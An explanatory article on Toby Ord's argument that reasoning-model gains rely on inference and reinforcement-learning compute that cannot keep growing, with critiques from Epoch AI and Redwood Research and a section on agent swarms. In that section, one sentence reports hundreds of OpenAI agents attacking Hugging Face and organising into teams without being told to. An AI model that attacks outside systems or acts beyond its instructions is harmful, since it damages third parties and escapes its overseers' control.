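# Do the gains of AI reasoning models depend on compute growth that cannot last?

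## Where a language model's compute goes, and why its growth is disputed

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Developers have improved these models largely by using more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Until about 2024 most of the extra compute went into larger training runs on more text. Since then much of it has gone into training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and into letting them write out long stretches of working before they reply. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming rose steeply. In 2025 Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argued in a series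 of essays that this newer approach would soon become too expensive to continue at the same pace. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have since disputed parts of the argument.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

The developer first pretrains the model by having it guess each next token in a very large body of text. After each guess, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's site, puts the training text of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about ten trillion tokens and its weights at about one trillion.

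Reinforcement learning (RL), as used here, comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, a checker tests the result, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. During an attempt the model writes a chain of thought, intermediate working where it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. These chains can be long. The first version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME, an American exam for the strongest secondary-school mathematicians. A reasoning model is one that has learned through RL to work this way before it answers.

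Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer. Each token the model writes takes another pass through its weights, so an answer with thirty times as many tokens takes about thirty times as much compute. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord compared pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to the time the employee then spends on a particular report.

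A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every answer. If pretraining and RL together cost $100 million, that comes to ten cents an answer over a billion answers and one cent over ten billion. The inference cost per answer does not fall with volume in this way. If a longer chain of thought raises the cost of running the model from one cent an answer to thirty, a billion answers cost $300 million instead of $10 million, and the bill grows in proportion to the number of customers. Ord writes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that such costs "can't be made up in volume", and that the large companies were already starting to spend more on serving their models than on training them.

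Training and use are less separate than this arithmetic suggests. A larger pretraining run usually produces a larger model, which needs more compute per token for as long as anyone uses it. Running a model can also be part of training. A developer can run a model at great length in the laboratory, then train a model on the results so that it gives equally good answers with less reasoning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero as the precedent. DeepMind let a network search ahead through possible moves, trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the cycle over 29 million games. The finished program was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055, already a professional's level, without it. The network had therefore permanently gained much of what the search contributed. When Ord wrote in October 2025, it was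 an open question whether the same cycle would work for language models.

### Logarithmic returns

Compute usually yields logarithmic returns, meaning that multiplying it by a given factor adds about the same amount of performance each time. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test at a cost of $1 a question, and every tenfold rise in spending adds ten points. It then scores 50% at $10, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000, so the first ten extra points cost $9, the next ten $90 and the last ten $900. Going from 40% to 70% takes three orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, more spending. Researchers tend to plot such results on a chart whose horizontal axis gives every tenfold step the same width. The points then fall on a straight line, which makes progress look steady even though each gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

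Test points are a poor measure of a model's value, though. The step from 60% to 70% might be the one that makes customers willing to pay. Ben West raised this in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which Tremlett and Ord (2026) opened on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed to an OpenAI post in which the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and read it as a claim that the value of better models grows as fast as their cost. Ord did not doubt the figures, but he thought it likelier that revenue set how much compute OpenAI could afford. He did not believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. Neither had data on how a model's value changes with its capability, which would be needed to settle the question.

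### From pretraining to reasoning models

Between 2018 and 2023, developers mainly scaled pretraining. OpenAI increased pretraining compute by a factor of about a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, or roughly a hundredfold for each new generation. Late in 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI and its competitors had got disappointing results from even larger runs. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and soon retired it. Ord sees a kink in the curve at that point, though he told 80,000 Hours that performance is hard to measure here and that not everyone agrees.

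By then OpenAI had already found something else to scale. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) announced o1, the company's first reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Two charts showed o1's AIME accuracy rising with compute, one with the compute OpenAI had used for RL and the other with the compute o1 used to think about each problem. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers on them, and much of the later dispute depends on the slopes of the two lines.

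OpenAI previewed o3, a successor to o1, in December 2024. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1. It could also use far more compute to answer a question. The preview version wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica while working on one visual puzzle that Ord says his ten-year-old can solve in a couple of minutes.

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the change as a normal part of scaling, saying that what developers scale changes a bit every so often. Ord thinks it breaks the pattern, because money that used to buy a better model for every later user now buys a better answer to one question.

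### The argument as a chain

Ord set out his case in eight essays, and one of the earlier ones was *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025). Together, the essays support a chain of five claims.

1. Most of the gains of reasoning models came from longer answers. Ord compared one of Anthropic's reasoning models with the ordinary model from which he assumes Anthropic built it. On three tests he attributes the larger part of the improvement to longer chains of thought, and somebody has to pay for those at every use.

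2. RL needs far more compute than inference for the same gain. By Ord's estimate, an improvement that takes 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much RL.

3. RL has used up its cheap start. While RL took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold rise moved the total for training only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once RL has caught up with pretraining, another tenfold rise moves the total from 2 to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord judged in October 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI had reached that point with its model Grok 4, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off.

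4. Agents cost more per hour of human work as their tasks get longer. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running code. METR, an organisation that tests what agents can do, rates them by time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The cost of running the model on such a task, divided by the hours a skilled human would need for it, is its hourly cost. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, finds "moderate evidence" that the hourly cost of the leading models is rising exponentially.

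5. So the trend cannot last. If capability comes mainly from spending that recurs, if that spending grows faster than the work it buys, and if RL no longer offers a cheap alternative, then the growth in compute has to slow, and some of the progress slows with it.

The claims about RL matter because RL is the obvious alternative to longer answers. If developers could get the same gains by paying once for training, they would have little reason to worry about long answers. The claim about hourly cost matters because spending more on a larger task is not a problem in itself. An agent that spends $20 on a ten-hour task is as good value as one that spends $2 on a one-hour task. Greenblatt makes this point in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, with models taking on larger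 tasks at a similar cost relative to human labour. He allows for exceptions, and thinks the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad are probably one.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that spending on extra inference is often more efficient where a model can already solve a task. But it disputes how long the cost burden lasts and how well it has been measured. The price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, so an answer that is prohibitively expensive at a model's launch may be affordable two years later. The figure of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts without numbers, from a period when RL was so small a part of OpenAI's costs that the company had little reason to make it efficient. If either objection is fully right, the argument still describes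 the newest models in their first months, but it no longer establishes a general limit.

Ord's conclusion is milder than "cannot last" suggests. In his February 2026 thread with Tremlett, he expected companies to keep scaling pretraining, RL and inference together, and guessed that scaling would become perhaps half as important to progress as it had been since 2020. He expected most of the slowdown in 2027 or later. He estimated that RL had room for about one more tenfold rise before it matched pretraining, and for another after that. He added that a benchmark that ignores cost might keep climbing while costs rose steeply. Fast progress on benchmarks during 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against his claim, which makes the claim harder to test.

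### Whether something cheaper would take over

People often add to this argument that if language models become too expensive to improve, a cheaper method might overtake them, but that claim needs separate support. One candidate is brain-like AGI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's name for a general AI that would use learning algorithms similar to the brain's. All five claims above could be true without any such method being close. Someone would have to find a method that reaches the same abilities with much less compute before language models get cheaper or their developers find something new to scale. Ord leaves open the possibility that developers will find something new to scale. He compares it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, whose steady trend may consist of many short-lived improvements. A new improvement of that kind might prolong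 the lead of language models just as well as end it.

### Three meanings of "unsustainable"

People who call compute growth unsustainable may mean that AI work costs more than human work, that nobody can raise the money, or that there are not enough chips and electricity. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

In the METR data that Ord used, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. An agent that costs more per hour is a poor replacement for that engineer, though a company might still pay for one that works faster or for an answer that no available human can supply. Because prices fall, an agent may be too expensive only temporarily. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a system that did human-level work at ten cents an hour would transform the economy at once, while one that cost $10,000 an hour might change very little at first. How soon the expensive system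 mattered would then depend on how fast its price fell.

Developers can run short of money even when every agent is worth more than it costs, because they pay for a training run before they earn anything from the model. If returns are logarithmic, a series of equal improvements might cost $1 billion, $10 billion and then $100 billion. Companies' revenues and investors' patience limit how far the series can go, and the limit rises when either grows.

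Chips and power limit how fast compute can grow, even with more money, because factories and power stations take years to build. In an extreme case, Ord roughly estimates that using RL to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times the total training compute of Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. That would mean replacing each of those chips with five data centres as large as the one that housed them all, and using five years of the world's electricity. The same limit applies to inference. If a new model needs a hundred times as much compute for each task, a company's existing chips can handle only 1% as many tasks with it.

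## What longer answers and more agents add to performance

Ord's first claim, that reasoning models owe most of their gains to longer answers, rests on charts that plot a model's test score against the compute it spends on each question. OpenAI's two o1 charts of September 2024 made such charts popular, and many readers thought they showed faster progress than they did. Ord explained why in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

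### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

Logarithmic scales are usually on the vertical axis. Charts of Moore's law use one there because the number of transistors on a chip grew from thousands in the early 1970s to tens of billions by 2020, too wide a range for an ordinary scale. A straight line on such a chart means exponential growth in something people want, and the scale makes that growth look smaller than it was. OpenAI put the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis, which shows compute, so its chart makes the exponential growth in compute look smaller. On an ordinary axis, the same points would rise steeply at the left and then run almost flat, with the best results far off the right-hand edge of the page.

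Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so over a wide enough range of compute the points trace an S-curve rather than a straight line. The curve is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Most of the gains come between scores of roughly 20% and 80%, where a straight line fits well. Ord's rule of thumb is that a model needs about 100 times as much inference to go from 20% to 80%.

If the S-curve is logistic, the most common kind, each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same number. Under the rule, two such rises take a model from 20% to 80%, which means from odds of one to four to odds of four to one. The odds grow sixteenfold in total, or fourfold with each rise, so the score goes from 20% to 50% to 80%. The next tenfold rise takes it to 94%, where extending the straight line would have predicted 110%, and one more takes it to 98.5%. The same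 tenfold rise in compute therefore adds 30 points in the middle of the curve, 14 points from 80%, and about 4 from 94%.

Comparing two models on such a chart makes sense only where they used similar amounts of compute. When OpenAI previewed o3, it reported 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, against 32% for o1. But o3's cheaper setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's cheapest setting, and its more expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much, at about $3,000 a puzzle. An untrained person will solve one for about $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on this kind of puzzle, which must have helped by some unknown amount. Ord thought o3 probably did better for the same money, but he called the chart weak evidence because the points for the two models never overlap.

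Ord would want to see the whole curve change. If a new model moves the curve to the left, the cost of every score falls by the same factor, which he considers useful but modest when costs grow exponentially. He reads the step from the preview of o1 to the finished o1 as a shift of this sort, by a factor of about three. He would be more impressed by a higher ceiling or a steeper slope. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, an old technique in game-playing programs. If a program examines every line of play, the number of positions it must check grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. At its best, this halves the exponent, so the program can look twice as far ahead with the same compute. In 2024 METR published a chart comparing people with several language models, including a preview of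 o1, on machine-learning research tasks with different time limits. The people's curve was clearly steeper than the models' curves.

### What repeated guessing achieves

A model can produce a straight line on these charts without reasoning any better. Ord points to *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper in which Bradley Brown and colleagues had language models attempt the same problem tens, hundreds or thousands of times and took the best attempt. The problems included software bugs, programming contests, formal proofs and school mathematics. In most cases, the scores rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%, much as o1's did.

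The reason is that the questions on a test vary in difficulty. If a model gets a question right once in a hundred tries, ten attempts give it about a 10% chance of at least one success, a hundred give it 63%, and a thousand make success almost certain. The test also contains questions that the model solves half the time, one time in ten and one time in a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore brings roughly the next hardest group of questions within reach, even though the model itself has not changed. If the groups are of similar size, the score rises by a similar amount each time.

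Repeated guessing works only where a quick check can pick the right answer out of a thousand wrong ones. A test suite can do that for a program, and proof-checking software can do it for a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for a legal brief or a business plan. In a long chain of thought, the model can in principle notice a mistake and build on what it has already worked out, which repeated guessing doesn't allow. Ord guesses that o1 does beat repeated guessing, since OpenAI would otherwise hardly have needed so long to develop it. The o1 chart cannot confirm this because its compute axis had no numbers and it had no line for repeated guessing.

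### Dividing one model's gain between RL and longer answers

A reasoning model can improve on its predecessor by giving better answers of the same length or by making good use of much longer ones. Only the longer answers add to the cost of every use. In October 2025, Ord tried to measure how much of one model's improvement came from each source.

He needed a reasoning model and the ordinary model its developer had built it from. Companies rarely disclose the base model. Following Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, he used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model and assumed that its base model was the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users nicknamed Sonnet 3.6. Epoch AI had published both models' scores and the number of tokens each wrote per question.

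Sonnet 3.7 can run with different amounts of thinking, so it gives several points on the chart, while Sonnet 3.6, the base model, gives one. Ord fitted a line through Sonnet 3.7's points, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. At the number of tokens Sonnet 3.6 used, the line was above Sonnet 3.6's score. He called this gap the RL boost, because both models were writing answers of equal length there. He attributed the rest of the gain, along the line to Sonnet 3.7's longest answers, to inference.

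He did this on three tests. MATH level 5 is the hardest tier of a set of competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice papers for the AIME.

| Test | RL boost | Inference boost | Share from inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
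| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's and cost about 30 times as much. The 28-point gain therefore works out to about 19 points for each tenfold increase in inference, well below the 30 points that Ord's rule of thumb implies. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take over 1,000 times as much inference. On GPQA Diamond, the 15-point gain took more than ten times as much compute, so the rate was below 15 points per tenfold increase. Either the rule overstates this model's gains, or the model was already on the flatter part of its S-curve.

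Ord's figures divide the gain by cost, to show who pays for it, and they don't imply that RL was unimportant. RL taught the model to use a chain of thought 30 times as long. Without RL, none of the 34-point gain on MATH level 5 would have appeared, since an ordinary model told to write more soon stops improving. Without the longer answers, 28 of the 34 points would have been lost. The shares these facts suggest add up to well over 100% because much of the gain needed both RL and longer answers. Ord himself attributes most of the gain to the inference that RL makes possible. For a company deciding how much to charge, the division by cost is the relevant one.

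### Why Ho and Berg got about half

Ho and Berg compared the same pair of models and concluded that RL and longer reasoning had each contributed about half of the improvement. Sonnet 3.7 outperformed Sonnet 3.6 even with its thinking switched off, which they attributed to RL. They attributed the further improvement with thinking switched on to the extra tokens.

Ho and Berg noted that Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched off still wrote about twice as much visible working as Sonnet 3.6, and they treated this as a source of uncertainty. Ord's fitted line allows a correction. On that line, doubling the length of an answer added nearly 6 points on MATH level 5, about as much as the whole RL boost. If the model without thinking lies on the line, Ho and Berg's method attributes about 12 of the 34 points on that benchmark to RL, while Ord attributes 6. On GPQA Diamond, their method could attribute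 as many as 13 of 24 points to RL, just over half.

Most of the disagreement is about whether an answer twice as long counts as the same answer. The longer answer costs twice as much, and Ord has the stronger argument on recurring cost. But the two results are closer than "half" and "92%" make them seem. Even Ord finds that RL provided more than a third of the gain on GPQA Diamond, the test with the least mathematics.

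### How much weight the split can bear

Ord assumed that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 from Sonnet 3.6, but it may have started from something better. He argues that a better starting model would only strengthen his conclusion, because his method counts every improvement at equal length as part of the RL boost, whatever caused it. He is right about that, but his method could also underestimate the boost. If Anthropic had already given Sonnet 3.6 some RL of the same kind, its starting score would include part of RL's contribution, and the method would miss it.

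Fitting a straight line is unreliable for scores near zero, as Ord acknowledges for OTIS Mock AIME. A model scoring close to zero sits on the flat part of its S-curve, where an improvement in ability barely moves the score. Suppose a base model scores 5%, RL raises that to 9%, and longer answers then raise it to 54%. In points, RL contributes 8% of the gain. Measured by how much it multiplies the odds of a right answer, the natural measure on a logistic curve, RL contributes about 20%. Ord reports that no S-curve he could fit changed the order of the two, perhaps because longer answers contribute more by either measure, as they do in this example. Still, the 92% credited to longer answers is probably too high.

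The result also comes from a single pair of models by one company, tested on questions with short, checkable answers. Ord asked for the same analysis on other companies' models, and thought comparing successive generations of reasoning models would be even more valuable. More RL should move the line up, or to the left, and should let the model use even longer chains. He suspected from the ARC-AGI results that the slope usually stays the same. But outsiders cannot easily check this, because a new release differs from the last in many ways besides its RL, and those differences would inflate the apparent gain from RL.

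He has looked at one such pair informally. In February 2026, replying to a post by Redwood Research's Greenblatt, he wrote that he had expected o3, with its extra RL, to do better than o1 at every level of compute, but that this turned out to be wrong. If o1 matches o3 over part of the range, the extra RL added nothing there at equal compute, which fits the Sonnet result. But this is only one more pair, and it also comes from the early days of reasoning models.

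Greenblatt's objection that larger tasks naturally take more tokens applies less to Ord's three tests, because they all hold the size of the question fixed. In Redwood Research's account, the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the size of the job, as a person's hours do, up to a point where the returns level off. Better models can take on larger jobs before reaching that point. On this account, the logarithmic pattern describes what happens when a developer pushes a model past that point or holds the size of the question fixed. Larger tasks cannot explain the extra tokens on MATH level 5, where the questions stayed the same, but they could well explain much of what agents use.

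These tests are also limited as measures of general ability. Ord has written on the Effective Altruism Forum that RL, and to a lesser degree inference scaling, helps mainly with skills where a program can check the result and companies care enough to train heavily. He thinks benchmarks have therefore become a poorer guide to other skills than they were when developers mainly scaled pretraining.

### Turning long answers into training data

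Distillation is the strongest reason to doubt that the compute for long runs must be spent again for every answer. It means training a model on the results of those runs, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. With a language model, the developer discards the answers that fail a check and trains the next model on the rest, often with the reasoning shortened.

The economics can be very favourable. Suppose the developer spends $10 on each of a million problems, or $10 million in all, and the next model can then give in a one-cent answer what used to take a thirty-cent one. The developer saves 29 cents per answer and recovers the $10 million after about 35 million answers, far fewer than a popular model gives. The calculation leaves out the cost of training and assumes that the whole gain carries over, but the estimate could be far off and the developer would still come out ahead.

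According to Ord, most of the effects of inference compute on AI governance depend on whether it mostly serves customers or mostly feeds training. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's response, likewise raises distillation and synthetic data as ways around the limit he describes.

Sonnet 3.7 gives some idea of how much of the improvement had become permanent by early 2025. Its RL boost, the improvement that remains without longer answers, was 6, 9 and 4 points, much less than the long answers achieved. One round of training cannot show what several rounds would do. If distillation works well, the RL boost should grow with each generation when evaluators hold answer length fixed, and the cost of reaching a given score should keep falling. Prices have fallen, as Epoch AI points out, though cheaper chips and more efficient software also bring them down.

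Distillation would not remove the expense of the newest results, because a developer has to generate the long answers, at least in the laboratory, before distilling an ability from them. Like repeated guessing, it also depends on an easy way to check answers, since a model trained on unchecked answers learns their mistakes too. Distillation does change how long the expense lasts and who bears it, which may matter more than the price at launch for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

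### Many agents on one task

Since 2026, developers have had another way to use inference compute. They can run a "swarm", in which many copies of a model work on one task at the same time and send each other messages. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes the change partly to training, because OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching a goal together. According to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

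In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and divided the work among teams without being told to. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had taken a few days to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Ord regards swarms as a new form of inference scaling, and he estimates how effective they are in a short post called *Swarm Scaling*. Jack Clark (2026) quotes its main findings in *Import AI 475*. Ord borrows a parameter, λ, from economists who study how much faster larger teams finish a job. They call it the "stepping on toes" parameter because people who work side by side duplicate effort and get in each other's way. For agents, it means that N agents perform as well as one agent that writes N to the power λ times as many tokens as each of them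 does. If λ is 1, ten agents perform as well as one that writes ten times as many tokens, and if it is 0, they perform no better than one of them alone. For swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, in line with economists' estimates for human teams.

His main figure is that ten times as many agents improve performance only as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. That range comes from raising ten to the power 0.5, which gives about 3.2, and to the power 0.7, which gives about 5. By the same calculation, a hundred agents match one agent with 10 to 25 times as many tokens, and the remaining three-quarters or more of the compute goes to duplicated work and coordination.

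Customers get faster answers in exchange for the wasted tokens. In Ord's example, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well. Each of the four wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they worked at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. This matches a λ of 0.5, because the square root of four is two. By the same arithmetic, a swarm of a hundred would use 4 to 10 times as many tokens in total and take between a twenty-fifth and a tenth of the time.

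That can be worth paying for when a task is very long. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 23 days to write a chain of thought of 100 million tokens. A hundred agents with a λ of 0.5 would need a little over two days, at ten times the cost. A single agent on the same hardware could not finish that soon, however much was spent.

By Ord's rule of thumb, a single agent needs about 100 times as much inference to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark. Combining this with his λ implies that a swarm would need between about 700 and 10,000 members to make the same gain, if each member writes no more than the single agent did when it scored 20%. This assumes that λ stays constant at that size, which is a large assumption because gains from very large swarms may diminish faster.

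The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 reports results for 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. According to Understanding AI, most of the benefit came from going from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Brown has been similarly cautious about the Navier–Stokes result. He said he had no evidence that it needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not run the comparison because it would cost so much. He would not give the swarm even 10% of the credit, which he thought belonged to the underlying model. His view counts against explaining the newest results mainly by inference, but he is an employee judging his own company's unreleased model, and outsiders cannot test his claim.

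In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that swarms of agents can solve problems faster. But he finds that when the goal is to solve harder problems, the gains from extra agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he says there is less experimental data than he would like.

One source of the limit is the structure of the task. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Wenhao Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps in which each step can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. A coordinator sends a new agent to any step that is ready. If a task has 100 one-hour steps and 20 of them must be done one after another, a single agent needs 100 hours and a swarm of any size needs at least 20. The swarm can be at most five times as fast, and most of a large swarm would be idle. Chai also scores each run by the share of steps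 finished and by the best result among them. The simulated tasks imitate the search for a good training recipe, which needs only one excellent result, and finishing more steps does not guarantee one.

Some evidence favours using teams of agents. In September 2026 researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, compared teams with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. The teams still scored higher on certain benchmarks, and on one task, only a team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. Understanding AI says it is an open question whether this holds beyond a few examples.

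A swarm of agents might plausibly help on long jobs because a model can attend to only so much text at once, up to a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that limit, the software has to compress the earlier working into a summary, and the model continues from the summary. Ord expects the returns to longer reasoning to drop at that point, so a swarm may become competitive with a single agent on jobs of many millions of tokens. He doubts that the advantage is large. Ten agents that each write 900,000 tokens avoid compressing their own work, but they cannot read all of one another's, so they also have to rely on summaries.

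For routine work, adding agents raises the recurring cost, and a customer who can wait will do better with one agent. Discoveries are different because their cost does not recur. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a single $100,000 query might solve a research problem that a $100 query could not. Once a proof is found, everyone can use it without running the model again, so OpenAI will not have to pay again for the one its 10,000 agents produced.

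## How much reinforcement-learning compute a gain takes

More RL could spare developers from using extra compute on longer answers every time a model runs, but only if the amount of RL compute needed to replace that inference is reasonable. Ord argues that it is not, relying heavily on one estimate, that matching 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much RL.

### The 10,000x estimate

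The figure comes from two charts OpenAI published with o1. Both plot accuracy on the AIME on the same vertical scale, over a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, o1's accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80% with more inference, and from about 33% to about 66% with more RL. Ord reads the RL line as half as steep as the inference line, so a given gain needs twice as many orders of magnitude of RL as of inference. Going from 20% to 80% takes two orders of magnitude of inference, so it should take four of RL.

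OpenAI originally left the numbers off the compute axes of its charts, so the hundredfold range seemed uncertain. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a paper version of Ord's essay from November 2025, reproduces a copy of the charts on which OpenAI marked the relative amounts of compute, and these confirm the range. OpenAI has not disclosed the absolute amounts.

The figure of four orders of magnitude is rounded, though. The RL line gains 33 points over two orders of magnitude, or about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 3.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly 4,000x. If the scores instead follow a logistic S-curve, the answer is 10,000x again. On that curve, the hundredfold increase that takes scores from one-third to two-thirds multiplies the odds of a right answer by four. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by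 sixteen, so it takes two hundredfold increases.

Error in reading the chart matters more than the choice of scale. If the RL line ran from 30% to 70%, the logistic calculation would give about 1,900x, and if it ran from 36% to 64%, about 66,000x. An error of three percentage points either way at each end, which is less than half a question on the 15-question AIME, is enough to produce this 35-fold range.

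The estimate is steadier over a single tenfold increase in RL compute. On the logistic reading, ten times as much RL doubles the odds of a right answer, and ten times as much inference quadruples them. Doubling the odds through inference alone takes the square root of ten, or about 3.2, times as many tokens, so a tenfold increase in RL is worth about as much as tripling the length of the answers.

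### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI showed a longer training curve in the video that launched o3. The curve covers o1 over three orders of magnitude of training compute and o3 over one more, on a different version of the AIME. The score rises from about 26% to 88% over this 10,000-fold increase. Ord takes this as some confirmation of his rule, and the numbers agree with it. At this curve's rate, climbing from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times as much compute if the score is measured on an ordinary scale, and about 4,500 times as much on the logistic one.

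The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one company trained both models and tested them on the same exam, and most of the longer curve repeats o1's results. The last tenfold step compares two different models, and OpenAI may have made other improvements between them besides adding compute. The presenters also did not say what the horizontal axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) argues that it must be RL compute, since a model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute could hardly have scored 25% on such a hard exam.

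The charts may also make RL look more efficient than it is. They plot accuracy against training compute alone, so an outsider cannot tell whether the answers grew longer during training. The answers probably did, since RL teaches a model to use longer chains of thought. If so, part of the RL line's slope comes from extra inference, and RL at a fixed answer length would do worse than 10,000 to 100.

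Ord also compares finished models. If his rule holds, o3, which had ten times o1's RL, should need about a third of o1's tokens to reach the same score, and OpenAI's chart of the two models shows roughly that gap. Similarly, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its scores on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL, but Ord inferred that tenfold figure from the pattern, so this comparison cannot test the rule. The comparison with o1 is also weaker since Ord acknowledged in February 2026 that o3 did not beat o1 at every level of compute.

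He has no training curves for other companies. He notes that their models were roughly as good as OpenAI's both before and after RL, and concludes that none of them can be scaling RL notably better than OpenAI. But two companies can produce similar models with quite different amounts of RL compute, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they used.

### From 10,000x to a million

Ord also asks how much RL would match one of the hundredfold increases in pretraining between GPT generations. Andy Jones, who worked with programs that play board games, estimated in 2021 that a 100-fold increase in training is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI reached a similar figure in 2023. A 1,000-fold increase is three orders of magnitude, and under Ord's rule RL needs twice as many as inference for the same gain, which makes six. A jump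 like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would therefore take about 1,000,000 times as much RL.

Ord calls this an educated guess. The exchange rate between training and inference comes partly from board games, the doubling comes from one exam, and the calculation assumes that both rates hold over a far wider range than anyone has measured. Small errors in these rates change the result a lot because they affect an exponent. If the climb on the AIME takes 3.6 orders of magnitude of RL instead of four, the million becomes about 250,000. If the RL line were three-quarters as steep as the inference line instead of half as steep, the million would become 10,000.

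These points do not make a GPT-sized jump from RL alone feasible with the methods of 2025. Ord's comparison with five years of the world's electricity implies that training Grok 4 took as much as the world generates in about two and a half minutes. Since RL made up only about half of Grok 4's training compute, a millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by about 500,000, which would halve the electricity needed but leave the conclusion the same. Even 10,000 times Grok 4's electricity would be about 18 days of world output. Ord finds such poor returns plausible because a model learns far less per unit of compute from rewards than from predicting text.

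But developers do not need a jump of that size to keep selling better models. They have to decide whether the next tenfold increase in RL compute is worth its price.

### What the next tenfold increase costs

The RL compute needed for a gain depends almost entirely on how much RL the developer already does. In the table, pretraining compute is fixed at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Rise in the total when RL grows tenfold |
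|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09x |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8x |
| 1 | 2 | 5.5x |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2x |

If Ord's rule holds, every row gives the same improvement, about as much as tripling the tokens in each answer. In the top row, Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3, this takes 9% more total training compute. In the third row, where RL has caught up with pretraining, it takes 5.5 times as much. He estimates that by late 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold since developers began, while total training compute had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would raise the total far more, because RL compute is no longer tiny next to pretraining.

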